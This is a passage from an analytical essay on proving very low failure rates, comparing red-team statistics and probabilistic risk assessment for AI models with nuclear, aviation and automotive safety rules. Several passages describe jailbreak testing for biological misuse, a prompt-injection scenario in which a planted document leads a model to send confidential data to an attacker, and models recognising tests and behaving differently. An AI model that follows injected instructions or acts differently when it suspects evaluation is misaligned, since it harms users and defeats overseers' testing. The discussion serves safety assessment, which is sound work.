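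For a conventional system, those reasons might come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, specifically the share that proved sound in long service. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who knows nothing else. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With ten successful predecessors, a new system's chance would be 92%. An AI developer could make this argument only if it knew that its ten earlier models had met the goal, and it would face the same measurement problem for each of them. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

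With these starting beliefs, conservative Bayesian inference cannot support a claim that the system is better than its design goal, no matter how much failure-free testing is done. Once failures occur, it can also require more testing than the classical calculation. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 43 fatal accidents, it requires about 16 times as much driving, even though the assessor starts out 90% confident.

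The method is conservative about the prior distribution, but it assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that independence is at best an approximation, because a system often makes several decisions in a row in the same situation. They also find that if a log records only that a car's safety monitor was wrong, and not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still end up dangerously optimistic. An AI company's log would have the same weakness if it did not distinguish harmless requests that a filter blocked from dangerous ones that it let through.

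### Ten thousand failed attacks on an AI model

In a hypothetical example, a developer hires testers to get dangerous biological instructions out of a model. They make 10,000 attempts and none succeeds. By the zero-failure bound, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 attempts in 10,000 succeed. If real users make a million such attempts, up to about 300 could succeed without contradicting that claim.

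To show a success rate of at most one in a million attempts, the developer would need 3 million failed attempts. This is far more practical than 3 billion flight hours, since software can generate the attempts and many copies of the model can answer at once. Butler and Finelli made a similar exception, noting that testing can establish extreme reliability for a system that acts rarely in service and can be run much faster than real time in tests.

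The upper bound depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose ten testers made the 10,000 attempts, 1,000 each, and none succeeded. If each attempt is a trial, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000 per attempt. But a risk limit concerns attackers, who can also try 1,000 times, so each tester should count as one trial. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for only ten trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% per attacker.

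Automated testing has a similar problem. If a program produced the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic attacks, the model's answers to the variants of one attack are probably correlated. In the worst case, the test contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 100.

Errors in marking loosen the bound further. If the software that checks the model's answers recognises only half of the successful attacks, the developer has to double the bound to 6 in 10,000. Someone with the right expertise has to check a sample by hand to estimate the share that the software misses.

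### Why the trials may not predict real use

The probability of success does not stay fixed, because attackers search for an approach that works, repeat it and share it. If the testers missed a phrasing that always gets past the safeguards, the 300 successes in the example are no longer an upper limit. The true number may be close to zero until someone finds the phrasing and very large afterwards. A longer test with the same methods does little to rule out such a phrasing.

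Testers also have to choose prompts that resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini made this a condition of any prediction from test data, and added that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. Suppose one real attack in 1,000 uses a language that the testers never tried, and the safeguards always fail in that language. A million real attempts would then produce 1,000 successes, more than three times what the bound allowed, and the 10,000 test attempts would not have revealed this. For biological attacks, there are almost no recorded real attempts to sample.

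A model may also recognise from the wording of a prompt or an artificial setting that it is being tested, so unlike a relief valve, it may not behave the same way in a test as in use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel under Yoshua Bengio, concludes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

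A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. If its behaviour does change, fewer of the trials are useful. Suppose the model in the example recognised 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts as tests and refused for that reason. Only the other 2,000 are evidence about real attacks, so the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000. This assumes that the 2,000 are typical. The most dangerous scenarios may also be the most artificial, which would leave the developer with the least evidence about them. If the model recognised every attempt and refused for that reason, the clean record would give no bound on its behaviour in real use.

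How much old evidence still counts after an update depends on how confident the developer is that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car whose software has changed. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it can reuse all of the old record. If it is only 99% confident, it needs new testing equal to a little more than a quarter of the original test, and at 80% confidence, about two and a half times the original test. AI developers change a model's training, instructions, tools and filters, and any of these changes could open a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. A developer who wants to carry over old results therefore needs separate evidence that the change did no harm.

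### Building the number from a scenario

If analysts cannot observe enough failures to measure a risk directly, they can estimate it step by step, as reactor engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's result.

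Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a version for general-purpose models:

1. The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and points of access, along with the parts of society that it could affect. For each item, the assessor asks what harm becomes possible if that item reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same.
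2. The assessor traces the steps from each hazard to a harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a misleading document in a collection that the model consults. The model later retrieves it, follows the instructions hidden in it and sends confidential data to the attacker.
3. The assessor places the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.
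4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the people who decide.

The method favours breadth over precision, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible for finding neglected risks, but the resulting estimates can be too coarse to show whether a numerical limit is met. For example, a limit of 1 in 500,000 per year falls inside the band from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, so a scenario in that band might meet the limit or exceed it.

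Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the reactor method does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the figures. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may cause harm in ways that nobody had mapped. Most of the numbers in an AI assessment therefore have to come from expert judgement.

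Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. For each type of attack, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows.

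The measured inputs are scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In a Delphi study, experts estimated what those scores imply for each quantity, saw one another's reasoning and revised their estimates. Language models simulating experts supplied further estimates. Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from the resulting ranges many times and combined them, so each result is a spread of possible values. The results indicate that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the relative size of these effects differs between the nine models.

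This approach comes much closer to a risk estimate than a benchmark score does. Its weakest step is converting a score into a real-world probability, which rests on judgement. Simulated experts can supply many estimates with little effort, but they may share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

An invented risk model with four inputs shows how quickly uncertainty grows. It estimates how often an AI model contributes to a biological attack that kills at least 50 people. For each input, the experts' 90% range runs from one-fifth to five times the best estimate.

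| Input | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers who try to use the model | 2 per year | 0.4 to 10 per year |
| Chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Chance that this attacker makes and releases a pathogen | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40 |
| Chance that the release kills 50 or more people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 |

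Multiplying the best estimates gives 1 in a million per year. If the errors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, some cancel out, and the 90% range runs from 1 in 25 million to 1 in 40,000. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything at once, the range widens to between 1 in 625 million and 1 in 1,600. Touzet and colleagues find that published work tends to neglect these links between estimates.

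In the earlier example of five developers, the limit for a single pathway was 1 in 500,000 per year. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is well below this limit, but the mean (about 1 in 150,000) and the 95th percentile (1 in 40,000) exceed it. Whether the limit is met again depends on which figure the rule uses.

A developer will not get a precise estimate of risk by spending its whole budget on attacking its own model to test the safeguards. Even if it knew the second input exactly, the top of the range would fall only from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 60,000, because the other three inputs would be as uncertain as before.

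The calculation also covers only one pathway, so the range above leaves out completeness uncertainty, which comes from scenarios missing from the analysis. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### What one biology trial measured

The third input depends partly on how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, which researchers can study by experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

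Four people in the group with language models (about 5%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (about 7%) in the group without them. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it.

Hong and colleagues narrowed the range by pooling results from the individual tasks. They estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but a regulator that allows at most a 50% increase over the internet alone could not tell from this result whether the models met that limit.

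A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 5% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 870 participants, almost six times as many. The larger trial would still measure what novices can do with harmless stand-ins, but a risk estimate also has to cover trained biologists and people working in groups.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no published laboratory trial of the same kind with models released in 2026. A developer who uses the figure of 1.4 for a current model is assuming that more than a year of progress has made no difference. Adjusting the figure upwards means relying on judgement again, because no study has yet established how gains on biology benchmarks translate into laboratory success.

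### The inputs and the missing data

An estimate of the risk from AI misuse needs at least the following inputs.

| Input | Data available in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number, skill and aims of attackers | Government intelligence; developers' own records of misuse | Developers rarely see the intelligence, and past attackers may not resemble those whom better models attract |
| Chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | Attacks by hired testers and automated programs | Few independent attackers, unrepresentative prompts and methods that change after release |
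| Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test | Tests before release; monitoring of real use | No accepted way to correct test results for models that recognise tests |
| Help that the model gives an attacker | Benchmark scores; one randomised biology trial with 153 novices | A wide interval, models from mid-2025 and no skilled participants |
| Chance that the attacker then causes severe harm, and how much | A few historical cases; expert estimates | Too few events to check whether the experts are right |
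| Links between the inputs | Statistical methods from other industries | Touzet and colleagues find that published AI estimates tend to neglect them |
| Pathways that the analysis left out | Lists of hazards, such as the one by Wisakanto and colleagues | No way to measure how much risk is missing |
| Effect of updates since the last test | Repeat tests on the new version | No agreed rule for how much of the old evidence still counts |

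## How reactor and aircraft rules combine several tests

Engineers who cannot confirm a very low failure rate by observation have to rely partly on other evidence. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3 (2018), describes one of the most detailed multi-part tests in use, which combines an estimate of risk with requirements for safety margin and defence in depth.

The guide covers only changes to nuclear plants that already have a licence and use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. An operator might want to test its valves less often, or keep the reactor running for longer while a backup generator is under repair. To do so, it asks to change the plant's licensing basis, the set of rules, design documents and commitments under which the plant holds its licence. The guide is not binding, so an operator may use another method if it can justify it.

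The NRC presumes that the existing plant already has adequate defence in depth, and asks how the change would affect it. The test is easier to apply this way because the reviewer can compare the plant before and after the change. A new kind of system, however, has no approved design for such a comparison.

### The five principles

The operator has to show that the change follows five principles:

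1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the national safety goals.
5. The operator will monitor its effects.

The change must meet all five, so a very low risk estimate does not make up for the loss of a protective layer. The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators drop any measure that goes beyond the legal minimum of adequate protection and adds too little safety for its cost. It chose the stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and because problems in design, construction and operation keep coming to light even in a mature industry.

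An operator first describes the change and finds out why the original requirement existed. It then analyses the effects, plans how to introduce and monitor the change, and submits the request. It may return to an earlier step as it learns more.

Monitoring matters most when one change affects many components. If an operator halves the number of tests on every valve of one type, the same deterioration could build up unnoticed in all of them. The NRC expects the operator to phase in such changes when uncertainty is high, and to be able to detect deterioration long before it endangers the public.

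### Four layers and seven considerations

The NRC describes a plant's defence in depth as four layers. The design should withstand hazards and keep disturbances rare. If a disturbance occurs, safety systems should prevent core damage. If the core is damaged, the containment should hold the radioactive material. If material escapes, shelter, evacuation and the plant's distance from large populations should protect the public.

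The operator assesses the effect on these layers under seven considerations:

1. **Balance.** The change must not weaken any layer so much that it no longer gives acceptable protection.
2. **Reliance on procedures.** Inspections, training and manual actions may make up for weaker equipment, but only to a limited extent.
3. **Redundancy, independence and diversity.** Redundancy means having duplicate equipment. Independence means that the duplicates do not need the same power, cooling or other support. Diversity means that they work on different principles or come from different manufacturers. The more often the plant needs a system, and the worse the result if it fails, the more of these it should have.
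4. **Common-cause failure.** The change must not introduce a shared cause of failure without a defence against it, or significantly weaken an existing defence.
5. **Barriers.** Radioactive material has to pass through the fuel's metal cladding, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building to escape. The change must not make these barriers much more likely to fail, separately or together.
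6. **Human error.** The change must not create important tasks that staff cannot perform reliably, or make existing errors much more likely.
7. **Design criteria.** The plant must still meet the intent of its original design criteria.

The operator has to address each consideration, even if only to explain why the change does not affect it. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can support the argument about balance but cannot be its only basis. The operator also needs a qualitative assessment of common-cause failure, because the PRA models only some types of it.

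None of the seven considerations has a numerical limit, and most depend on whether an effect is "significant". The NRC is slightly inconsistent about how to combine them. It expects the operator to show that the change still meets the intent of each consideration, but it also allows a finding that the effect across all seven is not significant. A lenient reviewer could use the second wording to excuse a serious weakness in one area. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the test better.

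### How the test judges margin

To pass the test for margin, a plant must meet the approved engineering codes and standards, and its safety analysis must meet the acceptance criteria in the licensing basis. An operator can propose different criteria if they leave enough margin for errors in the analysis and the data.

For example, long-standing US rules for emergency cooling limit the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). The limit is there because cladding heats up if a large pipe breaks and the core loses cooling water. Very hot cladding reacts with steam and can become brittle enough to shatter when cold water returns.

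Suppose a plant's analysis gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,050°C, against a limit of 1,204°C. The operator wants to let the emergency pumps start more slowly, which raises the peak to 1,150°C. The change uses about two-thirds of the original 154°C margin, but the plant still meets the criterion. The remaining protection consists of the last 54°C, the caution built into the calculation, and any distance between the limit and the temperature at which the cladding would fail. An operator can therefore give up much of its own margin and still pass, provided the limit is cautious and the calculation is sound.

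The NRC sets no general figure for sufficient margin, and its guidance on margin is much shorter than its guidance on layers. It relies mostly on the codes and limits that engineers have already agreed for each part of the plant.

### The numerical limits

The risk test uses core damage frequency (CDF) as a proxy for cancer deaths and large early release frequency (LERF) as a proxy for early deaths. All figures are per reactor-year.

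| Size of increase | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | NRC considers the change, usually without a calculation of total risk |
| Small | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | NRC considers the change only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 or total LERF is below 1 in 100,000, respectively |
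| Larger | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | NRC does not normally consider the change |

A change that clearly reduces a frequency meets the risk principle for that frequency. If there are signs that the plant's total risk is well above the limits, the NRC wants the operator to concentrate on reducing that risk, even if the proposed change would increase it only very slightly.

The change has to pass on both measures. For example, a change might raise CDF by 5 in 10 million, which is very small. If half of the additional accidents bypass the containment, LERF rises by 2.5 in 10 million, and the operator has to show that total LERF is below 1 in 100,000.

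The limits are deliberately approximate. A PRA is too rough to distinguish an increase of 0.9 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million. NRC draws the limits on a chart with gradual shading and reviews a change more intensively as its result approaches a boundary. An operator whose result is slightly too high can argue that the analysis was pessimistic or omitted a benefit. It must also look for harms the analysis missed, such as extra work for the control-room staff, and explain whether it could make the change with less additional risk.

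This flexibility depends on having an independent reviewer. Some operators may approve certain changes themselves under an agreed process, but the NRC does not let them treat the limits as approximate when they do. If a result exceeds a limit, the operator has to submit the change for review.

Many small changes can still add up, as they can when AI developers measure each new model's marginal risk against the previous model. A plant with a CDF of 5 in 100,000 could make 50 changes that each add 9 in 10 million. Each change would be very small, but together they would raise the CDF to 9.5 in 100,000, just below the limit. NRC therefore expects the operator to track the cumulative effect.

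### Limits on trading one risk for another

An operator can combine several changes in one request and have their net effect on risk assessed. This is useful when an improvement in one place does more for safety than a requirement the operator wants to relax elsewhere. But it also lets the operator offset a real increase in risk with a doubtful reduction.

The NRC limits such trades. If any individual change increases risk, the operator must calculate how much each change contributes and address the uncertainty in that figure. The package must not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor sequences into significant ones, or create significant new ones. The operator also may not offset added risk from relatively likely events, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, with reduced risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes.

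Suppose a package adds 2 in a million to CDF from tube ruptures and removes 3 in a million from earthquakes. CDF falls by 1 in a million overall, but the trade is still unacceptable. One good reason for this rule is that engineers have more experience of tube ruptures than of earthquakes strong enough to damage a reactor, so the increase is fairly certain, while the reduction depends on a much less reliable estimate. However, the rule can block a trade that would have made the plant safer.

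### Three kinds of uncertainty

NRC distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the PRA, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts give each number a probability distribution, and software uses these to calculate a distribution for the CDF. The operator compares its mean with the limits.

This calculation can go wrong when several components share an uncertain failure probability. Suppose analysts estimate that each of two identical valves in a plant fails on demand with a mean probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the means gives 1 in a million for both failing. But if this type of valve is less reliable than expected, both valves are more likely to fail. If the uncertainty is lognormal and the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the correct mean for both failing is about 7 in a million. The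 error arises even if nothing in the plant makes the valves fail together, because the analyst has treated one unknown probability as two independent ones.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about how to represent the plant. Experts disagree, for instance, about how to model human performance, common-cause failures and the behaviour of pump seals that have lost their cooling. Analysts can use a model that most of the industry accepts, or give several models different weights. They can also repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives, and the change should generally stay in the same region of the chart under each one.

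Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are known. For example, a PRA that covers only full-power operation leaves out accidents during shutdown. The operator can extend the analysis, apply stricter limits, argue that the omission would not affect the decision, or design the change to avoid affecting the missing part. There is no established way to calculate the effect of other influences, such as how well an organisation is run. The NRC accepts that the size of an unanalysed risk is difficult or impossible to determine.

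The main reason for keeping layers of protection and safety margins alongside the PRA's risk estimate is that they can help with risks the PRA does not cover, though neither guarantees protection. A containment building can limit the harm from core damage even if nobody foresaw the cause, unless the same cause also breaches the containment. A margin in cladding temperature can absorb an error in the cooling calculation, whether or not analysts knew about the error.

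### A change that passes on risk and fails on independence

In an invented example, a plant has a CDF of 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year and two emergency diesel generators, each cooled by its own water pump. To save on maintenance, the operator wants to remove one pump and use the other to cool both generators. The PRA estimates the added risk as follows:

1. The plant loses outside power for long enough to need the generators once in 50 years.
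2. The shared pump fails in 1 out of 5,000 such events, which stops both generators.
3. If both generators stop, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the staff cannot restore power before the core is damaged.
4. Multiplying these figures gives an increase in CDF of 4 in 10 million per reactor-year.
5. One in 20 of these accidents leads to a large early release, so LERF rises by 2 in 100 million.

Both increases are very small, and the total CDF stays well below 1 in 10,000. If acceptance depended only on these numbers, the change would pass.

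The change fails the other tests because one broken pump can now disable both generators. US design criteria, reproduced by What Is Nuclear, require on-site power supplies to have enough independence and redundancy to work despite a single failure. Under the first principle, the operator can request an exemption from this rule. Even with an exemption, the change would be inconsistent with defence in depth because it would remove the generators' independence and introduce a new common cause of failure.

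The PRA includes the shared pump, but its result now depends heavily on the estimate of how often that pump fails. If debris in the water intake makes the pump fail in 1 event out of 200, the increase in CDF is 1 in 100,000, which is 25 times the original estimate of the increase and at the top of the range for small increases.

The operator could reasonably object that the second pump prevents one core-damage accident in 2.5 million years, and that the same money might prevent more accidents elsewhere. If the estimate is right, the multi-part test has made the plant more expensive with almost no gain in safety. The reviewer accepts that expense as protection in case the estimate is wrong. The NRC allows one defence to replace another, so the operator could propose a different saving, such as replacing a generator with an air-cooled one that does not need the pump.

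### The newer US rules

Revision 3 still appears to be current in October 2026, although NRC has drafted Revision 4. A wider revision of US reactor licensing is also under way. In response to an executive order, NRC has proposed changes to Parts 50 and 52, the two older sets of licensing rules.

A separate rule determines which changes operators may make without asking for approval. In June, NRC (2026) accepted an industry method that uses risk information as an alternative to the rule's usual criteria.

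Advanced reactors needed a different approach because many of them use gas, molten salt or liquid metal as coolant. In some molten-salt designs the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" has no obvious meaning. NRC's Part 53, an alternative set of rules for licensing new reactors of any type, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can still use the older routes, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

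Part 53 is also a multi-part test, and it applies to first approval. The full text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, limits the radiation dose from design-basis accidents, a defined set of accidents that the plant's safety-related equipment must be able to handle. A person at the boundary of the exclusion area (the zone around the reactor that the operator controls) must receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two-hour period after the release begins. The same limit applies to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone over the entire time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The limit is a reference value for judging the design, not an acceptable dose for the public in an emergency.

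For other events, including very unlikely ones, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the regulator. The rule does not specify the metrics or the numbers. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) suggests ways to choose them and was open for comment until 21 September.

The applicant must also provide defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty about the analysis, the barriers, the equipment and the staff. The safety analysis for these other events may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust".

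The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for lacking a single, transparent standard of what is safe enough. It predicts that most applicants will fall back on established benchmarks, which would then become an unwritten standard. It also objects that defence in depth remains partly a fixed requirement, whereas a fully risk-informed rule would adjust it to the uncertainty.

The first objection is convincing, at least until final guidance supplies the numbers. The second is weaker because adjusting the layers to the uncertainty works only when analysts can estimate it. They largely cannot estimate completeness uncertainty, and a new type of reactor probably has more of it than an old one. Before the final rule, White argued that a comprehensive risk metric cannot establish adequate protection alone but can contribute to that finding alongside other safety limits and requirements.

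### The aircraft rule: extremely improbable and no single failure

Under section 25.1309 of the US and European standards for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" corresponds to a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour, a limit regulators derived from past accident rates.

The two conditions exclude different designs. A valve whose failure alone would destroy the aircraft is unacceptable even if it fails only once in 10 billion flight hours. Better evidence about the valve would not make the design acceptable, because regulators assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely. They also count several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so two computers that share a vulnerable power supply do not satisfy the rule.

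A design with two components can meet the single-failure condition and still exceed the numerical limit. Suppose a main component and its backup each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. If the backup fails unnoticed, it stays broken for 500 hours on average, so it is broken about 0.5% of the time. The main component therefore fails without a working backup once in 20 million flight hours, which is 50 times the allowed rate. If the crew checks the backup before every five-hour flight, the rate falls to once in 4 billion flight hours and the design passes.

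Regulators added a further test because of hidden failures like this, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted it in 2024. It applies where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. Once the hidden failure has occurred, the chance of a second failure causing the catastrophe must be remote, which means about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The backup in the example is broken 0.5% of the time, which is five times this last limit.

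The aircraft rule leaves a reviewer less room than the nuclear guide does to decide that the loss of a layer is insignificant, because a catastrophic single failure is unacceptable regardless of its probability. Most of the argument is about whether two failures are independent and whether the manufacturer has classified the consequences correctly.

### ISO 26262: three hardware metrics

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic and electrical systems in road vehicles, such as braking and steering controls. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

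For each hazard, the engineers set a safety goal, such as preventing the car from braking hard without reason. They then calculate three metrics for the hardware:

- The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal without a second fault.
- The latent-fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not consist of hidden faults, meaning faults that go unnoticed and become dangerous when another fault occurs.
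- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the estimated rate per hour at which such failures violate the safety goal.

If λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, S the rate of faults that violate the goal on their own, and H the rate of hidden faults, the first two metrics are

single-point fault metric = 1 − S/λ

latent-fault metric = 1 − H/(λ − S).

The standard gives these target values:

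| Rating | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Failures that violate the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 1 in 10 million hours |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 1 in 10 million hours |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 1 in 100 million hours |

Suppose a braking controller with rating D has 1,000 hardware failures per billion hours. Eight of these violate the safety goal on their own, and another 150 stay hidden. The single-point fault metric is 99.2%, which passes. Suppose also that a hidden fault can last for the car's whole life of 10,000 hours and removes the protection against other faults that occur 500 times per billion hours. Combinations of faults then add about 0.4 violations per billion hours, bringing the total to 8.4, which is below the limit of 10.

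The design still fails, because its latent-fault metric is only 85%. To reach 90%, the engineers have to detect about a third of the hidden faults, for example with a self-test each time the car starts. This barely reduces the calculated failure rate, but it makes the car's safety less dependent on the assumption that a second fault is rare.

ISO 26262 turns much of the judgement about layers into percentages that a reviewer can check. Their accuracy depends on the engineers' list of faults and their estimate of how many the self-tests catch. The three metrics cover only random hardware failures, such as a chip that wears out. Software errors and other design mistakes have no meaningful random failure rate, so the standard addresses them through requirements for the development process. It also requires a separate analysis of faults with a shared cause.

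The numerical limit for rating D is ten times looser than the aviation limit, and cars spend far more total hours in use than aircraft. If 10 million cars each run for 400 hours a year and their controllers just meet the limit, random hardware faults violate the safety goal 40 times a year. Many of these failures would not injure anyone, because the driver can sometimes recover and the road may be empty. The standard's target values are intended mainly for comparing a new design with trusted existing ones, and are not presented as a measure of acceptable risk to society.

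Neither the aircraft rule nor the three ISO 26262 metrics contains a separate test of safety margin. Aviation regulators require margins in other rules, such as the one that an aircraft's structure must generally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

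## Unsafe systems that each kind of test can accept

The multi-part tests for reactors and aircraft exclude some designs that a risk limit alone would allow, but people have approved unsafe systems under both kinds of test. A single risk estimate usually misleads because analysts left something out or averaged over it. When a multi-part test misleads, the more likely reason is that a system formally meets a condition without having the protection that the condition is meant to ensure.

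### What a single number leaves out

If analysts leave flooding out of a risk assessment, a reactor's estimated core damage frequency (CDF) is the same whether its emergency generators stand on a hill or in a basement beside the sea. The omission also discourages the operator from paying to move the generators uphill, because the move wouldn't lower the estimated CDF.

An average can hide a small chance that the system is far more dangerous than expected. Suppose analysts are sure that one reactor design has a 1 in a million chance of a severe accident per year. They think a second design probably has a 1 in 10 million chance, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have misunderstood its coolant, in which case the annual risk of a severe accident is 9 in 10,000. The mean is 1 in a million for both designs. If the analysts are wrong about the coolant, a country with 100 reactors of the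 second design can expect a severe accident about every 11 years.

Adding risks together can conceal who bears them. Suppose a factory changes its maintenance schedule, which cuts the expected deaths in the nearby town from 0.01 to 0.004 a year. The change also raises each of its ten maintenance workers' risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. Total expected deaths fall from 0.011 to 0.009 a year, so the change passes a test based on the total, even though each worker's risk is five times as high as before.

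A test that limits the risk from each accident sequence separately can also accept an unsafe system, because analysts can meet the limit by dividing one sequence into ten. For example, they can count a burst in each section of a pipe as a separate sequence. Nourbakhsh recounts in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety warned in 2007 that a limit on individual sequences might not be a sufficient test. The committee thought a curve adding up all the sequences would limit risk better.

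The metric may also measure only one of the ways a harm can happen. CDF does not count damage to used fuel in storage pools outside the reactor, although that fuel can release radioactive material if it loses its cooling. A plant could lower its CDF and still become more dangerous if it packed its storage pools more tightly.

### Two designs with the same estimated risk

Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 1,000 years at each of two plants. One plant has a single barrier that fails 1 time in 1,000. The other has two independent barriers that each fail about 1 time in 32, so both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Each plant therefore has an estimated 1 in a million chance of disaster per year, and a single-metric test treats them as equally safe.

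If the engineers are wrong about a barrier and it turns out to be worthless, the risk rises a thousandfold at the plant with a single barrier. At the plant with two barriers, the remaining one still stops 31 events out of 32.

| What is true of the barriers | Plant with one barrier | Plant with two barriers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One barrier is worthless | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
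| Each barrier has a separate 1% chance of being worthless | 11 in a million | 1.7 in a million |
| One shared flaw has a 1% chance of making every barrier worthless | 11 in a million | 11 in a million |

The plant with two barriers has twice as many barriers that might be worthless, but it is still safer if the reasons for doubting each one are unrelated. If one flaw could defeat both, the second barrier adds no protection against that flaw, and the two plants are equally dangerous again.

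Two modest barriers are also easier to test than one excellent barrier. By the zero-failure calculation, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails less than 1 time in 1,000, but only about 95 to show that it fails less than 1 time in 32. The tester can rely on these smaller tests only with a good argument that the two barriers fail independently. Without one, the tester has to test both together, and again needs about 3,000 trials to show that they rarely fail at the same time.

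### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

The same reasoning applies to the argument in a safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

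P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The term P(X | A) is the figure in the assessment, and P(not A) is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw.

Suppose an assessment estimates the risk at 1 in a million per year, but a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the assessment is wrong and the risk is actually 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the assessment is right contributes about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the official estimate. The figures are the same for the plant whose single barrier has a 1% chance of being worthless.

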